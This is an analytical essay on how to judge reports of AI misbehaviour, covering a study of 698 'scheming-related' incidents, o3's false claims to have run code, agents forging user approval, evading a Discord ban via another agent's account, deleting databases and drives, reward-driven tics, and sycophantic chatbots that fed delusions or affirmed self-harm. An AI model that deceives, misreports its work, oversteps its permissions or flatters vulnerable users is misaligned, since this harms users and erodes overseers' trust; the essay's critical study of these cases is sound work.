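The incident that scored 8 began when an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The response was disturbing, but it was public. Scheming has to be covert, so the study's highest-scoring case doesn't clearly qualify. It counts as "scheming-related", a broader label that also covers disobedience or concealment on its own. All 698 incidents carry that label, so headlines that call them 698 cases of scheming are wrong.

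Many of the incidents were destructive rather than deceptive. Claude Code ran a command that deleted a company's entire live system, including two and a half years of student work. Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, erased a user's whole D: drive when told to clear a cache. The researchers acknowledge that either could have happened because the model misunderstood its instructions. They found no catastrophic incidents.

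To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with Claude's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two people agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. This is a good result, but the 52 posts included chosen examples of each behaviour. Among the posts Claude scored for the study, only about one in 205 got a 5. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 posts that deserved a lower score, about half of the 895 posts scored 5 would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

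### Fakes, missing prompts and duplicates

Anyone can edit a screenshot. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, advertising and implausible claims, to choose the lower score when unsure, and to assume an ordinary error if in doubt. These instructions should remove clumsy fakes but not careful ones, which are designed to look plausible. When a case matters, the researchers suggest contacting the person who posted it. They prefer links to shared chats, which they say nobody can doctor, but a shared chat may not include the custom instructions the user gave the model beforehand.

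Missing instructions are a bigger problem than forgery, because an honest person can leave them out. Under the scoring rules, posts with unclear context lose points and behaviour that the user deliberately provoked scores 0, but Claude could judge both only from what the post showed. In the matplotlib case, the agent's owner later published its standing instructions. According to the study, they were not explicitly designed to cause such behaviour. But instructions can encourage an agent to be combative without mentioning blog posts, so the owner could still have influenced the behaviour without explicitly ordering it.

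The study also seems to include Dwyer's case, since one of its examples quotes the same sentence about the typos. According to the study's summary, Claude "generated a fake self-prompt authorising deployment" and deleted files. Dwyer mentions no deleted files and says that Claude fixed the typos with no real harm done. Someone who read only the summary would think the incident more deliberate and more damaging than Dwyer describes.

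The researchers handled duplicates with more care. A program grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, although their software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this "manual review". One story, about an agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, appeared in 112 posts, which the researchers counted as a single incident.

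The review also counted some events twice. It treated five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although two were later reports of events already on the list and one was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of the events, the deletion of a company's database, happened in July 2025, before the study period began. A handful of such errors could not produce the trend that made the study famous.

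### What the rise can show

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI and more complaints about it therefore can't fully explain the increase in incidents, which was also far too large to be chance.

But neither comparison accounts for the number of times people set an agent to work. If that number also grew about fivefold, the agents may have behaved no worse than before. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. That shows agents were widespread, but not how much their use grew between October and March. The study period included the release of OpenClaw, a popular free agent,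 and of several models built for long tasks.

A move from chatbots to agents could also explain why incidents grew faster than posts. A chatbot that says something odd gives the user an ambiguous screenshot, which scores 3 or 4, while an agent that deletes a folder after being told not to leaves a log of the instruction and the deletion, which scores 5 or more. As people gave more of their work to agents, a larger share of complaints would have scored high enough to count as incidents, even if the models were no less honest than before. Publicity may also have contributed. The story about the deleted emails spread in late February, and merging its 112 posts into one incident does not remove separate incidents that other people posted because they had read the story.

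The researchers recognise most of this. They say that their method cannot measure the rate at which models scheme, and that more agents, heavier use or changes in reporting could each account for the rise. They still think a sudden increase is worth investigating, and they are right, because models may also be scheming more, which would be dangerous.

The count later swung widely. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the centre's August update, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The daily average fell from a peak of 10.5 in March to about five in June, then reached a new high of 11.3 by early August. If the count measured only how models behave, they would have misbehaved about half as often in June as in March, then more often than in March by early August. New models might explain part of the swing, but so might a change in what people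 were posting about.

The study is more reliable as evidence that certain behaviours happen at all. In one incident, an agent lost access to the chat service Discord, then took over another agent's account to keep posting. If the report is genuine, that one incident is enough to answer sceptics, who could argue before the study that agents evade restrictions only in contrived experiments.

### The comparison with ape language

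In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had invented a phrase. Researchers reported similar feats by other apes, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, begging for an orange. Terrace had hoped to show that apes could use language, but his results ended most of the funding for the field.

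Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming repeats these mistakes. They wrote in July 2025, before *Scheming in the wild* appeared, and were criticising laboratory studies. They say they want better evidence because the danger might be real.

One complaint about these reports is that they rely on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Outsiders haven't seen the full prompts, so they can't know what other hints GPT-4 received.

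Summerfield and colleagues also object to prompts that lead the model towards the result. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then show it that someone plans to stop it. If the model resists, it may be scheming or just obeying the first instruction. As a control, they propose a harmless equivalent in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers just as much. If it does, the alarming result was due more to the story in the prompt than to the model.

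Their other main criticism is of mental terms such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments have not established. A model can play many characters, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be law-abiding.

*Scheming in the wild* is partly a reply to this. It quotes the criticism that researchers craft scenarios to encourage bad behaviour, and proposes studying ordinary use instead, since someone who asks an agent to sort their emails isn't trying to make it disobey. The UK AI Security Institute, where the critics worked, helped to fund the study. Studying ordinary use answers the charge of contrived scenarios well, but it answers the other criticisms less well. The 698 incidents are still anecdotes, chosen because somebody found them striking. The study has no record of the sessions in which agents obeyed, and usually none of what the user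 had told the model. It also attributes to models a "willingness" to disregard instructions.

The critics' argument also has a weakness, because one case can establish a risk even if it can't establish a motive. A company that has lost its database needs to know that agents can delete databases, whatever the motive, and one case shows that. The critics compare such reports to a tennis player calling a good serve out, where only a repeated pattern can distinguish cheating from a mistake. That is the right standard for deciding whether the player is a cheat, but the company doesn't need a repeated pattern to know what agents can do. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes help identify risks, and that fast progress may sometimes justify publishing before every control is ready. *Scheming in the wild* adds that simple incompetence becomes a less convincing excuse as models get better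 at following complicated instructions.

Both sides can therefore be right about different claims. A log can show that an agent gave a false account of its work, even if nobody has a theory of the agent's goals. Showing that it was pursuing a hidden goal requires the kind of controlled test that the critics describe.

### How o3 claimed to run code

Odd conversations with OpenAI's model o3 led to systematic tests. In April 2025 Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported on a pre-release version that had no tool for running code. A person asked it for a large random prime number. It gave a number, said it had checked it with a program, and displayed what it said were the program's output and running time. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then blamed a typing mistake, and said that a clipboard glitch had lost the real prime and that it had already closed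 the program.

Transluce followed up the anecdote by using software to search more than 1,000 conversations with o3, produced by human testers and AI agents, for similar behaviour. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own, outside ChatGPT. The team then tested other models in similar conversations and found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did. Because o3 had no such tool, every claim to have run code was false, and the team could count these claims without guessing at o3's intentions. But the AI agents were looking for this behaviour, so the counts don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

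Users soon encountered this behaviour anyway. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who found o3 smarter than any other model he had used but complained that it tried "to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts".

Transluce suggested explanations that don't require an intent to deceive. Training that rewards correct final answers may also reward confident guesses, and imagining a program's output may help a model solve some problems. o3 also could not see its reasoning from earlier turns. When someone asked how it had found the prime, it made up a plausible history instead of saying that it had no record. The tests did not establish which of these hypotheses was right.

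Later models give deceptive answers less often, at least by OpenAI's measurements. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's answers were deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. When asked about images that the testers had removed, o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9%. Deception has continued in newer models, though. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 presented calculations as web searches, and Opus 4.6 falsely reported saving files. IT之家 lists incidents from summer 2026 in which agents inserted made-up user messages to simulate consent, and one in which an agent copied its user's writing style in an order to delete source code.

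### Checking one report

Suppose a user says that an agent forged their approval and then acted on it. The user, the developer or an outside researcher could check the report in five steps.

1. Secure the log before asking the model anything. Besides the full transcript, save any visible reasoning and the label that shows who sent each message. Questions such as "Why did you lie?" add leading material, and in a long session they may push the harness into deleting the evidence.
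2. Recover the full instructions. These include the system prompt, custom instructions, memory, project files and messages from other agents. A forgotten line such as "don't wait for me to confirm" could explain a lot. The developer may have to supply the parts that users can't see.
3. Rerun the task many times from the point just before the false message, in a copy where the agent can do no damage. Use the same model, harness and settings, and count every run, including the honest ones.
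4. Vary the incentive. In half the runs, require approval before the agent can finish. In the other half, let it finish without approval, and keep everything else the same.
5. Look for an innocent cause, and test it as seriously as the sinister one.

If the agent invented an approval in 12 of 50 runs where it needed one and in 3 of 50 where it didn't, the difference would suggest that the invention depends on what the agent stands to gain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Equal rates would point to an error or a habit. The difference would not show that the agent knew the approval was false, or that it had a goal beyond finishing its task. To show that the agent knew, the tester would need reasoning or logs in which it distinguishes its own words from the user's. To show a further goal, the tester would need to find the agent steering towards the same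 unrequested result across different tasks.

Dwyer's case shows why the last step matters. In another session at about the same time, Claude was looking for cheap flights and asked whether it should search again for some missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer: "That's enough, thanks!" The reply didn't give Claude permission to do anything forbidden, but it did end an unfinished task. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) concluded in April that the harness was probably labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. Readers doubted this because people had reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The mix-ups also seemed more common when a conversation was close to the maximum length the model could handle.

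The sender labels in the raw log could distinguish these explanations. If the harness had marked the message about the typos as Dwyer's, the software was at fault and Claude's denial was an honest mistake. If the label was correct, Claude had misread or misrepresented its own words, and the next test would be to repeat the exchange in a much shorter session. A mix-up that disappears in short sessions, and is just as common when the agent gains nothing from it, is probably confusion. Confusion would still be a serious fault, because an agent that mistakes its own words for an order can delete a database without intending to deceive anyone.

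## Judging reports about a model's habits and character

Users also report that a model has become clingy or preachy, or that it keeps using the same odd phrase. These claims are harder to check than a claim about a deleted database, because each reply may be acceptable on its own. The complaint is about how often such replies come, or what the model is like after a hundred of them.

### What appears only after many turns

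Heavy users notice such habits, and find rare faults, because they read so many replies. If a model uses a pet phrase in one reply out of 50, someone who reads 100 replies a day will see it about twice a day, while a tester who reads 20 will probably miss it.

A model's behaviour can also change as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

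*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversation length affects models' replies, using conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave other models parts of these conversations and had each write the next reply. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time with another 350 earlier messages. Adding 100 messages increased the share of replies that fed delusions by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on flattery.

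Scoring replies one at a time can also miss a decline in the user. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows a person becoming psychotic (losing touch with reality).

### How users shape what they see

A language model continues the text in front of it, and after 200 messages the user has written much of that text. Someone who writes in a gloomy, mystical or affectionate way tends to get replies in the same style, and may take this for the model's own character. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This doesn't show who expressed romantic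 interest first, because the user may have been answering an earlier declaration from the chatbot.

Stored memory and users themselves can carry this influence into new conversations. One person in the study asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot wrote that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user had put the personality into these conversations, though its return could look like evidence that it existed independently of the user.

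It is hard to measure how much memory matters. *DelusionEval* gave the histories to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, and found delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. The paper suggests that the original chatbots may have had memory or system prompts that the rerun lacked. But it had picked these passages because they contained bad behaviour, so a rerun would probably have shown less of it anyway.

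### How goblins got into ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time, and it doesn't say how often ChatGPT used either word before the release.

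With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of goblins, and this time there was a clue in the data. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in an average Nerdy response as in any other. If ChatGPT had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

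The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, but that explained only part of the behaviour. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers and an automatic score rewards some of them. Its staff used Codex to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the training datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

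That did not explain the goblins in conversations without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. A habit rewarded in one setting had apparently spread to others. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, so OpenAI had probably reinforced the habit by reusing its models' answers as examples for later models to imitate. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a tic, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

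OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that users found this instruction after the release and wondered why Codex needed it. OpenAI then published its explanation, along with a command for starting Codex without the instruction.

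The explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence agree: where the goblins appeared most, what the reward favoured and how the habit grew during training. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the reward, but OpenAI doesn't report doing that. Users had noticed something wrong with the model's manner months before anyone knew why. They could not have found the cause, because only OpenAI could see the rewards.

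### Claude's bedtime reminders

In spring 2026 many users reported that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, some of them months old. Claude told one person to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight", and often told another to rest at 8:30 in the morning.

In *Issue*, the Hacker News thread about Vanik's logs, a programmer called kator described getting messages from Claude Code that it was late and time to stop. kator first blamed a deadline that Claude had accidentally picked up, since the messages had also begun to include lines like "we only have N days left". This was a sensible suspicion, because a user's mention of a deadline or of being tired can prompt the model to bring it up again. Vanik's phrase filter suggested that other people had the same problem, so kator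 searched 80 saved sessions for similar phrases. kator called the results "interesting" and did not publish them, but did share the search program, which other users could run on their own logs.

People offered several explanations, and a log search could help to choose between them:

| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| The user mentioned the time, tiredness or a deadline | Few reminders in sessions without such remarks |
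| The session is close to the maximum length the model can handle | Reminders late in long sessions, at any time of day |
| The company wants to save computing power | More reminders when its servers are busy |
| The system prompt encourages it | No reminders when the user calls the model through the API |
| The model learned it in training | Reminders through the API too, and in other harnesses |

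Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to save computing power, partly because the company had just arranged to get more. But a company can be short of capacity while it waits for more to arrive, so the logs would be better evidence. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the reminders "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix them in future models. This confirmed the habit, but its cause was still unknown in May 2026.

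### Accounts of chatbots feeding delusions

In spring 2025 a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Her partner believed that ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. She had read his chat logs and said ChatGPT talked to him "as if he is the next messiah". Other people replied with similar stories about their relatives, and journalists soon reported on them, including Tangermann in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*.

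A person with a delusion does not usually recognise it, so relatives are useful witnesses. They can see that the person has stopped sleeping or quit a job, but they may not know when the strange beliefs began, and they may read only the most alarming parts of the chat log.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected complete logs to find out what happened in such conversations. They recruited 19 people through a survey and a support group called the Human Line Project, and obtained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human readers for 77.9% of a sample. According to these labels, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. One chatbot told its user that an idea was the kind "that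 becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

The researchers manually checked every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. In 56.4% of these cases the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. They also confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others, but the paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged it.

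These logs show that chatbots said the kinds of things families had described. In some cases, journalists had also confirmed the real-life events. But the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. So the study can't show how common such conversations are, or whether the chatbots flattered these users more than others.

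OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month. But OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. If its detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would make up about 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07%.

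### Whether the chatbots caused the delusions

OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one adult in 230 has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis even if it made nobody ill.

Psychiatric records are better evidence that some patients got worse. Danish researchers searched doctors' notes for mentions of chatbots. According to PsyPost, they found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions (11 patients). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes about potentially harmful use became more frequent over time. Some of that increase could be because doctors who have read about "AI psychosis" are more likely to ask about chatbots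 and write down the answer.

Individual cases often have more than one possible cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The doctors attributed the episode to a substance he had taken, but the chatbot had appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The chatbot may have worsened or prolonged the illness without starting it. Illness can also lead people to spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use before a crisis may be an early symptom. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

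Researchers can test more directly whether a model feeds a delusion someone already has. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another model play a user with strange beliefs in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested ChatGPT's website with new accounts and temporary chats, so nothing carried over from earlier conversations. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice as GPT-5, a difference users had also noticed.

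GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. When the researchers tested the same API version of one model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. API tests may therefore be a poor guide to what ChatGPT users experienced.

*DelusionEval* also found large differences between models that received the same histories. Delusional behaviour appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies, 32.3% of those from the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage because it was often continuing its own earlier text, but the result is consistent with the complaint that it was worse than its predecessor in this respect.

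None of these experiments measures how often a chatbot's replies make a person ill. OpenAI could get closer to an answer if its staged rollouts gave a new version to randomly chosen users first. It could then compare what share of each group shows signs of delusion over the following weeks. A higher rate among people with the new version would be strong evidence that it contributed.

### Adele Lopez and the "spiral personas"

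Some of the earliest detailed work on these conversations came from people who study models in their spare time and publish on forums such as LessWrong, a site for discussing reasoning and AI. They can spend days on long conversations and follow up anything odd without first designing a study. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* appeared on LessWrong in September 2025, six months before the study of 19 users' logs.

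Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, and found a recurring pattern. A user announced that ChatGPT had "awakened" and given itself a persona, then posted the persona's manifestos about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Many also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez thought that most of these users were not psychotic, and that some of the relationships did no harm.

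According to Lopez, there were almost no such cases before January 2025, and they became common at the start of April. The flattering GPT-4o update came later that month, so it could not have started the trend. Lopez suspected an update on 27 March, and thought that ChatGPT's memory of past chats, introduced on 10 April, had also contributed. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, and the trend cooled in August, when OpenAI replaced that model.

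Later work supports some of this. In the study of 19 users' logs, every user discussed themes such as awakening and consciousness with a chatbot, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. In both experiments, GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-5 models to reinforce delusions. But nobody seems to have tested whether the March update or the memory feature was responsible, and GPT-4o may appear to have played a role in starting these cases partly because so many people used it.

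Lopez's list of risk factors is weaker evidence. It includes psychedelic drugs, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Lopez had no comparison group, and people who post about awakened AI on Reddit may differ from other ChatGPT users in all these ways even if none of them increases the risk.

Lopez also tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona with "the right sort of vibe". This suggests that the prompts have some effect, but we should expect any mystical prompt to get a mystical answer. A fairer test would mix the seeds with equally mystical texts not designed to awaken anything, and have a judge rate the replies without knowing which kind of text prompted them.

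The same problem affects Lopez's reading of messages that personas wrote in emoji and alchemical symbols. Several models gave loosely similar translations of one message, and Lopez took this as a sign that it carried some meaning. But the models might also find a message about healing and unity in a random sequence of the same symbols, and Lopez didn't test this.

The most disputed part of the post is its comparison of harmful personas to parasites that use people to spread. One reader objected that Lopez had said little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a suffering person has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, much as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that a persona can act like a parasite whatever its host's motives, and that flattery had given many of these users an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*,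 a later post by another writer, asks what the comparison predicts. This question matters because both accounts fit the posts Lopez collected. If belief drives the posting, people who stop believing the persona is sentient should also stop spreading its messages.

Other forum investigations concern quirks that are much easier to test. *What Claude Saw Below* describes how Reddit users discovered that Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre answers to the unfinished message "see the below —", including replies to questions they hadn't asked. Some users thought these might be leaks of other people's prompts. Anyone can try such a short message, as the author did on their own account. But a strange reply doesn't prove a leak, because a model can make up the missing question. To prove one, someone would have to match the text to something another person had sent.

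### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of people campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to bring the old model back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model. The campaigners knew GPT-4o very well, and many loved it.

Users objected to the replacement of GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts, of which about 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described practical reliance on it. Almost half of the posts about practical reliance also expressed attachment. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one Japanese user says GPT-4o was like a friend and writes, "I cried all morning", while an English-speaking user complains that the new version struggles with reasoning and contradicts itself. The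 complaint about reasoning can be tested on saved tasks. The Japanese user's account is good evidence of how the change affected that person, but not of which model was better.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic and loneliness, five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and used an automatic judge to score the replies out of 10. The average empathy scores did not clearly differ (8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 respectively). GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

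Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken this change in safety for a loss of empathy, but their data don't show that. They did not ask users what they had noticed, and they tested a small model through the API instead of the one that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The scores were also so close to the maximum that the judge might have missed a difference in warmth. Kirgis and colleagues found a large change on the website, where GPT-5 flattered people less. Some of the campaigners may have noticed this and called it coldness.

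Attachment can make people attentive to small changes in a model's tone, but it also gives them a reason to excuse its faults and blame its replacement for disappointments. After OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, many users suspected that the company had weakened it. They could have been right, but people who had just lost a model they loved were also likely to be disappointed when it came back. Users who campaigned for its return could test their judgement by trying to pick out GPT-4o in a blind comparison and by rating the replies separately for warmth and accuracy.

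*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified more than 57,000 of the campaign's posts, but committed members post repeatedly, so that total does not show how many users agreed.

### Checking for the user's influence

A user who thinks a model has a certain habit can test how much of it they are causing, mainly by changing the account and the messages separately. The user runs their own messages in a fresh account, with memory and custom instructions off. A friend with a different writing style then writes messages about the same subject, and the user runs those in both accounts.

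| Where the habit appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| In the user's own account, whoever writes the messages | Memory or custom instructions |
| With the user's messages, in either account | The user's style or subject matter |
| In both accounts, whoever writes the messages | The model or the product |
| Only in the old logs | Chance, or a change since then |

The user should write down a prediction before starting, including what would count against it. For the bedtime reminders, the prediction could be that Claude will suggest rest in at least three of ten sessions longer than 100 messages, and in no more than one of ten short sessions. The user should also list in advance which phrases count as suggesting rest. Otherwise they could easily see "good place to stop" and decide afterwards that it counts.

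Several people should then repeat the test without discussing it. If one user in ten would see the habit by chance, the probability that at least four out of five would see it is about one in 2,200, provided their tests are independent. The tests aren't independent if all five people paste in the same seed from Reddit, because any effect of the seed could appear in every test. The best volunteers haven't heard about the habit, and someone else should judge their transcripts without knowing which model wrote them.

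A test on a fresh account can also miss a real fault, such as a chatbot becoming dangerous only after months of stored memories. To check for this, the tester should copy the stored memories into the new account and compare the results with and without them. When a report involves a user's delusions, nobody should ask the person who was harmed to go through the conversation again. Researchers can replay a saved log instead, with the person's permission.

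## Turning reports into safety tests and release decisions

A developer can fix a fault that users reported and then reintroduce it in the next version, unless it tests for that fault before every release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, partly because it had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

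The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked good on its own. Another change was the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this reward helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. The company doesn't report retraining the model without it, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

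The evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of release testing. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test despite its testers' unease.

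The update reached everyone on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users complained that it flattered them, and some of the examples were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats one from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". By Sunday 27 April, users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

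### Ratings as a reward, reports as evidence

OpenAI had trained the model on users' feedback clicks, which helped to cause this fault, and users' written accounts then helped people find out what the model was doing.

If 6% of people clicked thumbs-up when a model flattered their business plan, and 4% when it criticised the plan frankly, a model trained to collect clicks would learn to flatter, even if every click were honest. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that the new reward was probably too easy to exploit, because a model trained on several rewards will always optimise the simplest one. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click a thumb.

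By contrast, anyone could read the exchange about hunger and see what was wrong, including people who had enjoyed being flattered themselves. But written reports would lose this advantage if a company also used them as a reward, because a model trained to attract fewer complaints could learn to make its faults harder to notice. For example, an agent that lies about its work will get fewer complaints if it lies more convincingly.

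Removing the reward based on users' clicks would not eliminate sycophancy entirely. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models that had only had their initial training on large amounts of text seldom gave up a stated answer when a user objected. Every version that had gone through later training did give up stated answers, though not all of them had been trained with a click-based reward.

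### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when it could not measure them well. It also promised to give its testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, publish known limitations and offer a choice of personalities.

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning what earns a good score. OpenAI's early measurements in real conversations are better evidence. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among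 paying users.

OpenAI also kept its promise about personalities, but the reward for one of them, "Nerdy", later led ChatGPT to mention goblins frequently. The company had again rewarded something it wanted without checking what else the reward encouraged.

By September 2026, some behaviour tests could stop a model before its public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. Another set of tests covers emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users, and scores every reply instead of only the last. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether testers' unease, without a bad score, has stopped a launch since 2025.

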